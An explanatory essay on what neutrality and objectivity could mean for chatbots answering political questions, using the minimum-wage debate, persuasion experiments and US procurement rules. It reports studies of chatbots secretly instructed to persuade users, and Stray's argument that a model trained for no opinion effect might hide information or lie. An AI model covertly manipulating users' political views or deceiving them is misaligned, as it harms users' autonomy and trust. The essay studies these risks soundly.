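# What procedural objectivity could mean for AI systems answering political questions

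## What it means to ask an AI system for a neutral answer

Chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude run on large language models, programs that learn from enormous amounts of text how to continue whatever a user types. *What Is The Political Content in LLMs' Pre- and Post-Training Data?* (Ceron, Nikolaev and colleagues, 2025) cites an estimate by Luettgau and colleagues that around 13% of eligible voters in Britain may have used conversational AI to inform their vote, and that this added to their political knowledge about as much as a web search would. Governments and AI companies say that chatbots' answers to political questions should be neutral or objective, but those words stand for several different demands, and an answer can satisfy one while failing another.

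### The minimum wage as a test case

"Should the minimum wage be raised?" is a contested question, meaning that informed people disagree about it because of values, evidence or both. It is currently debated in the United States, where the federal minimum has been $7.25 an hour since 2009. The Week's *Can anyone live on $7.25 an hour?* (2026) reports that even Democrats disagree on whether to aim for $15, $20 or more.

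The question is partly a factual one about what a higher minimum wage would do to jobs and pay. *The Budgetary and Economic Effects of S. 2488* (2023), by the Congressional Budget Office, the agency that estimates the effects of bills for the US Congress, covers a bill that would have raised the federal minimum to $17 by July 2029. The agency's average estimate was that 0.7 million more workers would be jobless in that year and 0.4 million fewer people would be in poverty. Over ten years, the affected workers as a group would gain about $151 billion, with $238 billion in higher pay for those with jobs partly offset by $86 billion lost through reduced employment.

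The research behind those figures is divided. The Congressional Budget Office says in the notes to its online calculator, *How Increasing the Federal Minimum Wage Could Affect Employment and Family Income*, that many studies have found little or no effect on employment and many others have found substantial reductions. Economists also disagree about how to summarise the studies, and Neumark and Shirley (2021) examine that disagreement in *Myth or Measurement*. The Economic Policy Institute, a think tank that favours a higher minimum wage, gives one summary in the title of *Most minimum wage studies have found little or no job loss*.

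More data might not settle the dispute over minimum wages and jobs, because the two sides can reach different conclusions from the same data. Cengiz, Dube and colleagues (2019) studied 138 increases in American minimum wages between 1979 and 2016 and found no overall loss of jobs. Neumark and Rodriguez-Lopez (2026) used the same sources and research design in *Modern Difference-in-Differences, Same Old Answer* and found significant losses. The earlier team had divided each state's employment by its population at the time. If people leave a state after its minimum wage goes up, that ratio can hold steady or even rise while the number of jobs falls, so Neumark and Rodriguez-Lopez held population fixed. They also counted jobs at every wage level, whereas the earlier team had counted only those paying near the new minimum. Dube and Lindner (2024) defend the earlier finding in *Minimum Wages in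 the 21st Century*, a long survey of the field. An AI system that tells a user "raising the minimum wage reduces employment" has in effect taken a position on technical questions such as which denominator to use.

The question also involves a value judgment about whose gains and losses count for more. Someone who accepts all of the Congressional Budget Office's figures can still take either side. The agency notes that joblessness could fall on a small group who are shut out of work indefinitely, or on a large group who move in and out of jobs and earn more while they have them. Employment estimates can't settle how much worse the first outcome would be, because that is a moral question.

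Framing, the choice of which effects to mention at all, is easier to miss. Among the columnists in The Week's roundup, Michael Hiltzik points out that the federal minimum of $7.25 still applies in 20 states, home to 129 million people, while Michael Saltsman points out that about 0.1% of hourly workers earn it. Both figures can be true, but the first makes the $7.25 minimum look like a national problem and the second makes it look obsolete. Similarly, the Congressional Budget Office's calculator shows that a higher minimum generally lowers the number of people in poverty but also lowers average family income, partly because business owners absorb some of the cost. Dube and Lindner cover prices, profits, productivity, firms opening and closing, and inequality, with a shorter look at health, crime and education. A three-paragraph chatbot answer has room for perhaps five of these effects, so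 there has to be some way of choosing them.

### How a model comes to answer as it does

A columnist who answers the question makes all these choices alone, but with a language model, many people make them at several stages, and most of those people never see the question.

A developer first trains the model to predict the next word across a huge body of text, mostly from the web, which somebody has to select and filter. Ceron and colleagues sampled the training data of three open models and sorted the documents into left-leaning, right-leaning and neutral. Only about 5% of the documents at this stage were political on average, but left-leaning ones outnumbered right-leaning ones in every collection, by between 1.66 and 2.55 to one. The sorting also needed judgement. The researchers remark that a plain description of a country's tax system takes only a slight change to become a text about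 its inefficiencies, which is arguably ideological.

Next the developer teaches the model to hold a conversation. The model learns first from example dialogues and then from feedback. People or other AI models compare possible answers, and the developer adjusts the model towards the ones they prefer. A rater who prefers a short, direct paragraph on the minimum wage to one full of caveats makes a small decision about what a good political answer looks like. Ceron and colleagues could examine this later training data for only one model. The lean was stronger at this stage, at more than four to one in the preference data and more than six to one in the example dialogues.

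Developers choose the material for both a model's initial training on text and the conversational training that follows, but researchers disagree about which stage does more to shape its political leanings. Ceron and colleagues found that models' stances on eight policy issues closely track those in their training text (an average correlation of 0.88), and that the pattern is mostly in place before the conversational training. Bladon and Bent (2026), in *It's the Humans, Not the Data*, reached nearly the opposite conclusion. They asked seven models, before and after conversational training, which of two countries had acted more justifiably in a series of invented disputes. Before the training, most models were close to even. Afterwards, six of the seven had shifted towards their developer's country or region, and Alibaba's Qwen 2.5 favoured China at odds of roughly 18 to 1. Both studies have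 limits. If each of the seven models were equally likely to shift in either direction, a split at least this uneven would occur about one time in eight, and Bladon and Bent acknowledge that the models may have had earlier leanings that a forced choice did not reveal. The correlation found by Ceron and colleagues does not establish a cause. The two findings may also be compatible, since attitudes to welfare and attitudes to China could well have different origins.

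Written rules also shape how a model answers political questions. In November 2025, Anthropic, the company that makes Claude, described how it rewards the model during training for answers that better match a list of traits, some of them about political even-handedness. It also uses a system prompt, standing instructions that the developer places before each conversation. The company says this method is not foolproof but can make a substantial difference.

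A system prompt can draw the line between fact and opinion case by case. In August 2026, the software developer Simon Willison quoted part of Claude Opus 5's system prompt on his weblog. Under this prompt, the model confirms as fact that a particular suspension took place, but treats the accompanying export controls as a political topic, giving "a fair, accurate account rather than sharing personal opinions". Someone at the company decided how to classify each. Outsiders can read only some of these decisions. Willison's weblog reported in September 2026 that important parts of the prompt remain unpublished. The report relied on a conversation with the model about its own instructions.

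### Accuracy, balance, even-handedness, neutrality, objectivity

People use these five words almost interchangeably when they complain about chatbots. They apply to different things.

Accuracy is a property of individual claims. "The federal minimum has not changed since 2009" is accurate regardless of who writes it or what surrounds it, so an answer can consist entirely of accurate claims and still mislead readers about the issue as a whole.

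Balance is a property of a single answer. A balanced answer presents the case for each main side without endorsing any of them. On the minimum wage, it would present the argument that raising it reduces poverty and the argument that raising it eliminates jobs.

Even-handedness means giving requests from opposing sides the same quality of help, so testing for it requires at least two answers. Suppose one user asks for an essay in favour of a higher minimum wage and another asks for an essay against it. Each essay should be one-sided, but both should be equally good. *Clash of Languages* (2026) tests for this with an automated grader, a language model that scores another model's answers against a written rubric. The grader receives the two opposing requests and their answers together. It also rates each answer for refusal and hedging, and the difference between the two answers' ratings shows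 whether the model refused or hedged more for one side.

Neutrality means not favouring one side of a dispute. It is the hardest of the five to define, because a developer can favour a side in its aims, its justifications or its effects. A developer may intend to help neither side, and may defend its rules with reasons both could accept, but its model's answers may still leave users more supportive of a higher minimum wage. That developer is neutral in aim and justification but not in effect. Neutrality can describe a single answer, a model's conduct over thousands of answers, or a company's policy.

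Researchers who need to measure neutrality have to decide for themselves how to define it. *Distilling Expert Judgment at Scale* (2026) holds that neutrality "does not admit a single scalar definition", sets different standards for different types of prompt, and settles for a verdict of approximate neutrality. *Grokipedia vs Wikipedia* (2026), which uses language models to grade encyclopedia articles, instead relies on a written eight-part definition. Its criteria include proportionate coverage of viewpoints, separation of facts from opinions, and an even tone, so a single score combines balance, something close to accuracy, and style. When the researchers deleted the definition and repeated part of the test, about 86% of the grades were exactly the same. The models' default standard for neutrality may match the written definition, or the definition may have had little effect on the grades.

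The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Scientific Objectivity* allows that claims, methods, results and scientists can all be more or less objective. But *Facts and objectivity in science* distinguishes objectivity from truth by pointing out that it makes little sense to call a method "true", while it is natural to call one objective. This is because objectivity concerns how people gain knowledge more than the sentence they end up with. In this sense, a model that gave an accurate and balanced answer on the minimum wage through a lucky draw of words would not have given an objective one.

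Balance can also be judged across all the models in use taken together. A country can have a fair press made up of partisan newspapers, provided they differ. It is doubtful that AI systems differ enough. Ceron and colleagues picked models whose training data did not overlap, but the stances in the initial training text still agreed almost perfectly across collections, with an average correlation of 0.96.

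### Eight senses of objectivity

In *The Irreducible Complexity of Objectivity* (2004), the philosopher of science Heather Douglas distinguished eight senses of "objectivity" and sorted them into three groups by the kind of process a person would examine to see whether the word applied.

Two senses of objectivity concern how people interact with the world. A result has manipulable objectivity if people can reliably use it as a tool to do something else, as microscopists use electrons to make images. It has convergent objectivity if several independent lines of evidence lead to it.

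Three of the senses of objectivity that Douglas describes concern an individual's reasoning. Detached objectivity means not letting wishes take the place of evidence. Value-free objectivity means keeping values out of the reasoning altogether, a far stronger demand that Douglas thinks philosophers should drop. Value-neutral objectivity means taking a considered middle position among the range of values, as in a good literature review. This is probably closest to what most people want when they ask a chatbot about the minimum wage, though Douglas adds that it is the wrong aim when one end of the range is, say, racist.

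The remaining senses concern social processes. Rule-based objectivity means anyone who applies the rules gets the same result, as in marking a multiple-choice test. Concordant objectivity means independent judges agree without having discussed the matter. Interactive objectivity means a claim has survived criticism within a diverse group under fair conditions.

According to Douglas, the eight senses of objectivity are linked by what people do when they call something objective. They are saying, in her words, "I endorse this and you should too", which asks others to trust it. A company that describes its model as objective is therefore asking users to rely on it, and they can reasonably ask which of the eight senses it has in mind.

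She also claims that none of the senses reduces to another. Fixed rules shut out personal whim but not values, because whoever wrote the rules decided what to count and where to set the thresholds. Convergent evidence doesn't reduce to agreement either, since one person working alone can collect it. She counts 42 possible reductions between the groups and discusses only the few most plausible, so one of the others might still work. The examples she does discuss already raise a problem for AI systems, because a developer could apply one rule consistently to every question about wages and the rule could still favour employers.

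"Procedural objectivity" here means objectivity as a property of how an answer is produced and checked, whatever its content. Some philosophers use "procedural" more narrowly, for the sense called "rule-based" here. Douglas does so, borrowing the label from the historian Allan Megill, and John, in *Objectivity in Science*, describes a "purely procedural" sense with the example of an examiner who blindly follows marking guidelines that she suspects are hopeless. Other philosophers use the word more widely. Douglas observes in a note that Arthur Fine's "procedural" objectivity seems to include all three of her social senses. The wider use suits AI systems better because selecting text, collecting feedback, writing rules and testing the result are all procedures, but only some of them consist in applying a rule. Reserving the word for rules would partly assume, before any argument, that a good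 rulebook is what makes an answer objective.

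## The view that political neutrality is impossible

*Political Neutrality in AI Is Impossible* (Fisher, Appel and colleagues, 2025) argues that political neutrality is impossible for AI systems in theory and, for now, in engineering practice. If this is right, governments and companies that demand neutrality are asking for something nobody can provide.

### The sceptics' case

Anyone who wants a chatbot to be fair to every side already believes in tolerance and civility, and some people reject those values. A user who thinks blasphemers deserve no hearing will not consider a chatbot neutral if it gives them one.

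A developer who chooses the middle position is not neutral either, because moderate views are political views too. A chatbot that recommended a $12 minimum wage as a compromise would be arguing for $12. *The Impossibility of Political Neutrality* (Iwasa, 2010) makes a similar point with a numerical example. Suppose two citizens want some public good in amounts of −4 and 6. The state can supply 1, which is equally far from both. If a third citizen wants exactly 1, supplying 1 favours that citizen, and no other amount is equally far from all three. In a real country, with many citizens, the chance that such an amount exists is almost zero.

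Fisher and colleagues argue that having a model stay out of politics altogether would not make it neutral, because inaction favours whichever side is already stronger, as when a country's neutrality in a war helps the more powerful army. If a chatbot declines to discuss the minimum wage, the federal minimum stays at $7.25, which favours people who want to keep it there.

Even a developer who somehow achieved political neutrality could not prove it, because the consequences of an answer are uncertain and outsiders cannot know the developer's intentions.

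Neutrality is hard to engineer because models learn from text and feedback that people produced, and they pick up those people's leanings. Models also choose their words partly at random, so one that is neutral on average can still give a slanted answer in a particular conversation.

### Neutrality of aim, justification and effect

Political philosophers have argued about neutrality since the 1970s, mostly about whether a state can and should be neutral between "conceptions of the good", or views about what makes a life worth living. In *Liberal Neutrality*, Alan Patten defines the main kinds of neutrality. A state violates neutrality of aim when it adopts a policy to make some conception of the good more or less successful. It violates neutrality of justification when its fundamental reason for a policy includes a judgement about how valuable a particular conception is. It violates neutrality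 of effect when a policy makes one conception more or less successful, compared with some baseline, and the state does nothing to offset this for rival conceptions.

The best-known defenders of political neutrality did not promise that it would have equal effects. John Rawls wrote that the state should do nothing "intended to favor or promote" any one comprehensive doctrine, his term for a person's whole outlook on life and morality. He claimed neutrality of aim for his own theory of justice, but not neutrality of effect. For Charles Larmore, principles are neutral if people can justify them without relying on their own controversial views of the good life.

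Joseph Raz, a critic of state neutrality, used a stricter definition. According to Iwasa, Raz counted an agent as fully neutral only if it helps or hinders the parties to the same degree, and does so because the effects are equal. This definition covers both the agent's effects and its reasons, so an argument that defeats it may not defeat Rawls's or Larmore's version.

### What each argument refutes

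The claim that silence favours the stronger side is only about effects. Iwasa retells an example that Raz took from Alan Montefiore, in which two children each ask their father to back them in a quarrel. The older and stronger child will win whether the father stays out of it or helps both equally. He can do either without wanting that child to win or thinking that child is right, so he can be neutral in aim and justification. Raz used the case to show that acting neutrally can be unfair, which assumes that the father is neutral. Read that way, the example gives a reason not to want neutrality, but it does not show that neutrality is impossible.

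The argument from training data also does not call the developer's aims or reasons into question. A developer with no wish to help the left can still end up with a left-leaning collection of text, as Ceron and colleagues' samples suggest. Its aims come into question only if it learns of the slant and decides to keep it. This obstacle is also a matter of degree, since Fisher and colleagues accept that recent methods have reduced bias along particular dimensions.

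The argument about the middle refutes one way of trying to be neutral, which is to recommend a point on the scale. A state has to pick a point, because the law must set some minimum wage or none, but a chatbot can explain the cases for $7.25, $15 and $20 without recommending any of them. That leaves no distance on the scale to measure. The chatbot still has to decide how much room to give each case, which is a milder form of the same difficulty.

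Only the argument from tolerance bears on how neutrality is justified. Iwasa quotes the legal scholar Michael Perry, who held that any defence of neutral politics must itself side with some contested view of what politics is for. *State Neutrality and Controversial Values in On Liberty* recounts Larmore's view that John Stuart Mill's political principles were neutral between ways of life, although Mill's case for them rested on the value of individuality, which many people dispute. Perry's argument shows that neutrality has no neutral foundation, but not that a policy built on a contested foundation must take sides in every dispute.

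Patten imagines the United States staying out of a quarrel between Denmark and Norway to remain friends with Sweden, which is also staying out. The motive is partial, but the Americans are still neutral between Denmark and Norway. Similarly, a developer might want neutral answers on the minimum wage because it believes that people should make up their own minds. That belief is a contested value, but it isn't a view about wages. Patten accepts that such neutrality does not extend to outlooks that reject the value behind it.

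Fisher and colleagues concede much of this near the end of their paper. They write that neutrality of justification may be possible for anyone who accepts that it rests on specific values such as tolerance, so the paper's conclusion is weaker than its title.

Neutrality is hard to check in both aims and effects, but that does not make it impossible. A judge can be impartial even though nobody can see into her mind. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Perfectionism in Moral and Political Philosophy* describes one response to hidden motives, which is to judge neutrality by the reasons officials give in public. Outsiders can do the same with the reasons an AI company publishes, and they can estimate effects by experiment.

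So neutrality of aim and neutrality of justification survive the sceptics' arguments, but they may be too weak. Patten imagines a state that establishes the majority's church, with no opinion about whether its teachings are true, only because this will make the state more effective and more respected. The state aims at good government and doesn't justify the policy by the religion's merits, yet the policy plainly favours one church. A company that biased its chatbot towards the governing party to keep a public contract would also count as neutral by these standards. The Stanford Encyclopedia describes a stricter version that also forbids favouring one side as a means to a neutral end, and the biased chatbot would fail it.

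Neutrality of effect has the opposite fault, because almost no policy satisfies it. Patten points out that even basic liberties fail the test, since boring and unpopular ways of life do worse where people are free to leave them. He prefers to compare what a policy offers each side. By that standard, a council is neutral if it opens a playing field to softball and cricket players on the same terms, even if too few people want to play cricket to make up a game.

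### Eight ways to approximate neutrality

Fisher and colleagues still propose eight techniques that developers can use to approximate neutrality. Some apply to a single answer, some to a whole system, and one to all the systems in use. In their notation, M is an AI system, x is what the user types, M(x) is the answer, and k is a threshold that somebody has to choose.

| Level | Technique | Formal definition | Main cost |
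|---|---|---|---|
| Answer | Refusal | M(x) = ∅ (the answer is empty) | The user gets no help, sometimes on harmless questions |
| Answer | Avoidance | dist(M(x), {y*}) > k (the answer is far in meaning from a direct one, y*) | The reply can confuse or frustrate the user |
| Answer | Reasonable pluralism | M(x) = {y₁, …, yₘ} (the answer contains all m reasonable views) | Someone must decide which views are reasonable, and weak ones can look as credible as strong ones |
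| Answer | Output transparency | M(x) = {yᵢ, b(i)} (an answer with bias i comes with a description of that bias) | The biased content can still do harm |
| System | Uniform neutrality | M(x given K) ≈ M(x given L) (different background information, K or L, makes no real difference) | The system cannot adapt to the user |
| System | Reflective neutrality | Each user Uⱼ with bias j gets a model Mⱼ with the same bias | Users hear their own views back |
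| System | System transparency | Mᵢ comes with B(i), a description of the system's bias | The bias is still there |
| All systems | Neutrality through diversity | Var({M₁(x), …, Mₙ(x)}) > k (the answers of n systems vary enough) | Contradictory answers confuse people, and unsafe systems may spread |

Avoidance is the least familiar of these. A model using it might respond to a question about what share of the budget should go to schools by saying that schools serve children between 5 and 18. Fisher and colleagues warn that a fact more closely related to the question can suggest an opinion. If the model replies that schools currently get 30%, some readers will take that as approval of 30%.

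Uniform neutrality can apply across users or across topics. A system should give the same directions for registering to vote whether the user lives in a liberal or a conservative state, and if it speaks warmly of Obama, it should speak about as warmly of Trump. The system would still be uniform if both warm answers were biased. System transparency could take the form of a "political nutrition label" showing where a model leans on various issues and who took part in training it. Fisher and colleagues warn that a government could write the label's categories to favour itself.

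Some of the paper's formulas allow behaviour that few people would call neutral. The definition of diversity requires only that answers vary, so a set of models ranging from the far left to the centre-left could meet it. The definition of avoidance is unclear about y*, which the paper describes in one place as a direct response and in another as the response the user prefers. On the second reading, a direct answer that the user dislikes would count as avoidance.

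### Whether approximation needs a target

The word "approximate" suggests that neutrality is a point a system can be nearer to or further from. Fisher and colleagues cite Raz in support, who wrote that neutrality "can be a matter of degree". But Iwasa reports that Raz argued in the same book that a state can neither achieve nor approximate neutrality.

The two statements are consistent once neutrality is measured against a baseline. Raz imagined a war between Somalia and Ethiopia in which Uruguay, which had no ties with either side, could supply something useful that only one of them lacked. If withholding it counts as hindering that country, then staying out is not neutral. But on the ordinary understanding, starting to supply it after the war has begun would break neutrality. Relative to either baseline, an observer can say which policy is further from neutral. Raz claimed that there are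 always several baselines, that they give conflicting results, and that nobody has rational grounds for preferring one. Wojciech Sadurski replied that the warring countries' reasonable expectations about their suppliers determine which baseline is right. Iwasa answers that reasonable expectations differ too.

Iwasa's own example shows how badly approximation can go without a sensible target. When the three citizens want −4, 1 and 6, the state can approach equal distance by supplying 1,000, an amount that none of them wants. The distances are then 1,004, 999 and 994, which are more nearly equal as ratios, since they are within about 1% of one another. But the gap between the largest and the smallest is 10, compared with 5 if the state supplies 1. Whether 1,000 is a better approximation than 1 therefore depends on the measure, and neither measure has much to do with why anyone wanted neutrality.

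The eight techniques have the same problem, because some of them conflict. A uniform system answers a socialist and a libertarian the same way, while a reflective one gives each an answer that leans toward their own views, so making a system more uniform makes it less reflective. *Neutrality, Political* argues that whether the principle of state neutrality calls for neutral reasons or equal impact must depend on the deeper values that justify it. Similarly, a developer that wants to protect users from manipulation has a reason to choose uniformity, while one that mainly wants to give users what they ask for has a reason to choose reflection.

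Degrees of neutrality make sense once someone defines what neutrality is. Larry Sanger, who co-founded Wikipedia, says that writing neutrally means laying out all sides of a disputed question without asserting or insinuating that one of them is correct. He thinks perfect neutrality towards all cultures and eras is probably impossible in practice, and he accepts that neutrality comes in degrees. By his definition, an editor can say that one article is less neutral than another because it leaves out a side or hints that one side is correct.

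Fisher and colleagues also had to choose a target for each type of question when they tested models released in 2024 and early 2025. For questions of political opinion, the target was reasonable pluralism, which means laying out several reasonable views. GPT-4o did this 99% of the time and DeepSeek's R1 69%, and R1 took a side without acknowledging it in 21% of its answers. Small differences between models mean little, because GPT-4o labelled the answers, including its own, and two people who checked a small sample agreed 75% of the time. For questions about universal human rights, the target was a direct answer, but Claude 3.5 Sonnet laid out several views 69% of the time. That counts as a failure only because the researchers had already decided that human rights, unlike the minimum wage, are not open to debate.

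### How far chatbots move political attitudes

None of the definitions of neutrality settles whether an AI company should be held accountable for its model's effects on users. That depends partly on how large the effects are.

*A Practical Definition of Political Neutrality for AI* (Stray, 2025) describes an early experiment by Potter and others (2024) that is unusual because nobody told the chatbots to persuade. People talked about politics with one of several models, which were instructed to include their "own subjective thoughts". Afterwards, people of all political leanings were more likely to say they would vote for Joe Biden, by up to two percentage points. Stray notes that this shift is larger than Donald Trump's margin in the popular vote later that year. A model instructed to keep its opinions to itself might have had less effect. In another early experiment, Fisher and others found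 that models with a deliberate political bias could influence people's political decisions even when people knew about the bias.

In later experiments, researchers mostly told the model to change people's minds, and they found larger effects. *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (2025), by Hackenburg and others, compared people who talked to a persuasive model about a British political issue with people who had no such conversation. Talking with GPT-4o moved opinions 2.94 points, or 41%, further on a percentage scale than reading a static message it had written, which implies a total effect of about 10 points. Between 36% and 42% of GPT-4o's immediate effect remained a month later.

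Chatbots can change what people do as well as what they think. In *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions*, Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues (2026) recruited 14,779 British adults and had a model talk to them for an average of about seven minutes about one of eight real petitions. The control group talked to a model about something non-political. The persuasive conversations raised the share who signed by 12.8 percentage points in the first study and 19.7 in the second. How much a version of the chatbot changed opinions was only weakly correlated with how many signatures it produced (0.05 across 15 versions in the first study and 0.18 across eight in the second), though with so few versions a moderate link could have gone undetected. Opinions shifted mainly among people who had not supported the petition, while signing rose mainly among people who already did.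 A test that measured only changes in opinion could therefore pass a chatbot that was very good at getting one side's supporters to act.

In all of these experiments the researchers arranged the conversation. Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026) tested something closer to ordinary use in *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*. They built their own chatbot, which 3,160 American registered voters used for four weeks before the experiment began. For the next eight weeks, some participants used a version secretly instructed to argue against their view of universal basic income, a regular government payment to everyone, whenever the subject came up naturally. Others used an unmodified version, and some of them had one openly persuasive conversation on the subject at the end.

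Eight weeks of hidden persuasion moved attitudes by 0.034 standard deviations, compared with 0.36 for the single open conversation. The researchers estimate that in a ballot on the policy, those effects would have come to about 1 and 21 percentage points. The hidden effect was smaller partly because the subject rarely came up. Even after the researchers added features to encourage talk about the economy, 40% of the people with the secretly persuasive version never encountered the subject. But the estimated effect on people who did get a persuasive conversation was still only 0.068, so a passing mention seems to be much weaker than a sustained argument.

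The low figure eases the worry that companies might slip politics into conversations about recipes, but it is less reassuring about the minimum wage question, because the user has raised that subject and wants to hear about it. Such conversations are a small part of chatbot use. Velez and colleagues cite a September 2026 Anthropic analysis in which about 5.75% of American conversations with Claude touched on politics, public policy or social issues.

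The same experiment shows how a symmetrical rule can have lopsided effects. The secret instructions were the same for both sides, except for the direction of the argument. But arguments for basic income fitted more easily into everyday conversation, and people given the favourable version had an average of 3.0 conversations that mentioned it, against 1.8 for the unfavourable version. The hidden persuasion moved opponents towards the policy by 0.057 standard deviations and supporters away from it by 0.022. In the open conversations, opponents moved less than supporters, by 0.22 against 0.42. The researchers had not planned these comparisons, so the exact figures should be treated with caution. Still, a developer that wanted the same effect in both directions would have to write a different rule for each side, and vary those rules for different kinds of conversation.

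### What a demand for no effect would require

Suppose a government went further and required that chatbots have no effect on users' political views. Stray describes how a developer could comply by repeating something like Potter's experiment many times, adjusting the model according to how far voting intentions moved, until they hardly moved. He argues that the resulting model would try to stop people from changing their minds. It would treat a user's shift toward a new view as an error to correct, even if good evidence caused the shift. The model might argue back, hide important information or even lie. Stray compares this to an older problem in robotics, where a robot penalized for any change to its surroundings will also resist changes that people make.

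Hackenburg and colleagues provide some evidence that opinion change and information are hard to separate. In their first study, the versions of the chatbot that people said they learned more from also changed their support for the petition more, with a correlation of 0.87. What people say they learned may be one-sided or false, so this does not show that the persuasion was legitimate. But it suggests that a developer who trained a model to have no effect on opinions would probably end up with one that taught people very little.

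A government could make the weaker demand that shifts in opposite directions cancel out. Stray's objection has less force here, since individuals could change their minds as long as the average stayed the same. But if the evidence on a question favours one side, informed people will tend to move toward that side, and the model could keep the average the same only by playing down the evidence. The model could avoid the problem without lying by refusing to answer, but then it would be no use to anyone who asked.

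For Stray, whether the shift towards Biden is evidence of bias depends on why people moved. Someone who learns from a chatbot how many jobs a higher minimum wage might eliminate may turn against the idea, and someone who learns how many people it might lift out of poverty may come to support it, but neither has been manipulated. If the chatbot gave everyone the jobs estimate and left out the poverty one, the answer would be flawed, and anyone could see that without surveying voters.

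Effects on attitudes can still be useful evidence if the comparison is right. During the four weeks before their main experiment, Velez and colleagues asked participants to discuss social media with the chatbot. Some got a version that presented social media favourably, and others got one that gave its pros and cons. The favourable version moved attitudes 0.168 standard deviations further in favour than the balanced one, and 0.101 of that remained three weeks later. Because both groups discussed the same subject, the difference measures what the tilt added, and people can still learn from the balanced version and change their minds. However, someone must first decide what the balanced version contains.

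## The view that objectivity means keeping to the facts

If objectivity means keeping to the facts, an AI system should report what the evidence shows and how certain that evidence is, and leave value judgments to the user. Asked about the minimum wage, it would give the Congressional Budget Office's estimates for joblessness and poverty and add that economists dispute the effect on jobs. The user would decide whether less poverty justifies any loss of jobs.

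Forum AI's *How to Train AI to Tell the Truth About Politics* states this view well. Its author, the Stanford political economist Andy Hall, advises Forum AI, which builds tests of how models handle political subjects. He wants models to represent what is known, admit what is uncertain, and give the strongest version of each competing reading when the evidence allows several. When the evidence is overwhelming, he wants them to say so and avoid false balance, which means treating a weak case as equal to a strong one. He found that some answers about the American and Israeli strikes on Iran in 2026 fell short of these standards. One ChatGPT answer relied entirely on Al Jazeera's reporting, while some models offered so many sides that users might not learn what was going on.

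Unlike other ideas of neutrality, this view doesn't require the developer to find a political midpoint or predict how an answer will affect voters. Users who distrust the developer can also check the AI's claims themselves.

### The view from nowhere and the value-free ideal

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy calls this conception of objectivity "faithfulness to facts". A claim is objective if it correctly describes some part of the world, no matter who observes it. A room may feel hot to one person and cold to another, but it has only one temperature.

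The philosopher Thomas Nagel described three steps by which people arrive at this idea. They first realise that things around them cause their perceptions. Then they realise that these things also affect other objects and exist when nobody perceives them, so their real nature may not resemble how they look or feel. Finally, they try to describe that nature independently of any perspective. Nagel called the result the "view from nowhere". Bernard Williams called it the "absolute conception" of the world and thought it could explain why things look different from different places.

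Keeping to the facts is appealing in politics because facts could settle disagreements between people who see things differently. But facts about the minimum wage are less like facts about temperature than they seem, because they can involve concepts that evaluate as well as describe. Brown discusses such concepts, including violence and well-being, in *Is Science Really Value Free and Objective?* Poverty is similar, because choosing a poverty line requires a view about what people need.

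Evidence also rarely tests one claim alone. The physicist Pierre Duhem pointed out that a prediction depends on background assumptions as well as on the theory, so when it fails, either could be wrong. The rival minimum-wage studies by Cengiz, Dube and colleagues and by Neumark and Rodriguez-Lopez make different background assumptions about population. Duhem thought scientists had to rely on "good sense" in such cases, and later philosophers argued that good sense includes value judgements. John Norton disagrees. He holds that facts about the subject justify an inference. In the minimum-wage case, these would be facts about how many people move between states when wages change. This may remove some value judgements, but the Stanford Encyclopedia expresses doubt that it removes them all.

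The value-free ideal is more modest than the demand to see the world from nowhere. It requires only that people keep moral and political values out of the assessment of evidence. As Brown describes it, values may influence which questions scientists study and how they treat the people they study, but not how they judge a hypothesis. The ideal is meant to prevent wishful thinking. Phillips-Brown (2023), in *Algorithmic neutrality*, imagines a scientist whose findings give a 50% chance that seas will rise at least four inches by 2050, but who reports 90% because that would help her party. A chatbot would commit the same fault if it exaggerated job losses from minimum wages because its developer disliked the policy.

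### Truth-seeking and ideological neutrality in American procurement

The US government has written a version of this view into its rules for buying AI. In July 2025, President Trump signed Executive Order 14319, *Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government* (Federal Register, 2025), which requires agencies to buy only language models developed in line with two principles.

The first, "truth-seeking", requires models to be "truthful in responding to user prompts seeking factual information or analysis". They must also "prioritize historical accuracy, scientific inquiry, and objectivity", and acknowledge uncertainty where reliable information is "incomplete or contradictory".

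The second, "ideological neutrality", requires models to be "neutral, nonpartisan tools" that do not slant their answers to suit an ideological dogma. The order gives diversity, equity and inclusion (DEI) as an example of such a dogma. Developers may not "intentionally encode partisan or ideological judgments" in a model's answers unless the user asks for those judgements or can readily find out about them.

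Truth-seeking means keeping to the facts. The ideological neutrality rule for developers is mainly about their aims, since it covers only what they do intentionally. It also allows a slant that the developer discloses, for example by showing the buyer the system prompt or test results.

The two principles can conflict. The order treats unconscious bias and systemic racism as DEI concepts, but whether people have unconscious biases is at least partly a question for psychologists. A model that accurately reported research supporting the existence of unconscious bias would be truthful, but an official could still accuse it of promoting dogma.

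The Office of Management and Budget (OMB), the White House's budget office, told agencies in December 2025 how to apply the order. OMB's *Increasing Public Trust in Artificial Intelligence Through Unbiased AI Principles* (2025), also known as memorandum M-26-04, repeats both principles but drops the words about DEI. Agencies must ask every vendor for four things:

- a policy on acceptable use
- a summary of the model, system or data, which often covers training, known risks and test scores
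- guidance for users
- a way for users to report answers that violate the principles

An agency can ask for more, particularly if the public will use the model. It might request the model's instructions for handling contradictory information, the results of the vendor's own bias tests, or details of a reseller's changes. If a vendor refuses to correct a violation, the agency can end the contract, and under the order the vendor must then pay to remove the system.

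The memorandum does not specify how accurate or neutral a model has to be. Hickok (2026), in *White House Takes Aim at Biased AI in Government, Leaves Key Gaps*, criticises it for letting vendors evaluate themselves and for requiring agencies to amend existing contracts only where practicable. Her main example is xAI's Grok. Her organisation and others gave OMB examples of Grok's answers, including some that appeared to doubt the established death toll of the Holocaust, but the government kept expanding its use of the model. If those examples are representative, the government failed to enforce truth-seeking in a case where the facts are not in doubt.

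By late 2026, agencies were applying the policy in different ways. The Pentagon issued guidance on 20 October with model contract language for both principles. Harper (2026) reports in *Pentagon issues guidance on AI procurements* that the guidance calls compliance with the White House directives mandatory.

The General Services Administration (GSA), which arranges contracts for much of the government, moved away from ideological neutrality in a new contract clause that took effect on 19 October. Will (2026) reports in *GSA issued an AI acquisition policy for new contracts* that the clause no longer bans "partisan or ideological judgments" and mostly avoids the phrase "unbiased AI principles", which several commenters had criticised. Contractors must instead make "reasonable efforts" to have the model answer factually.

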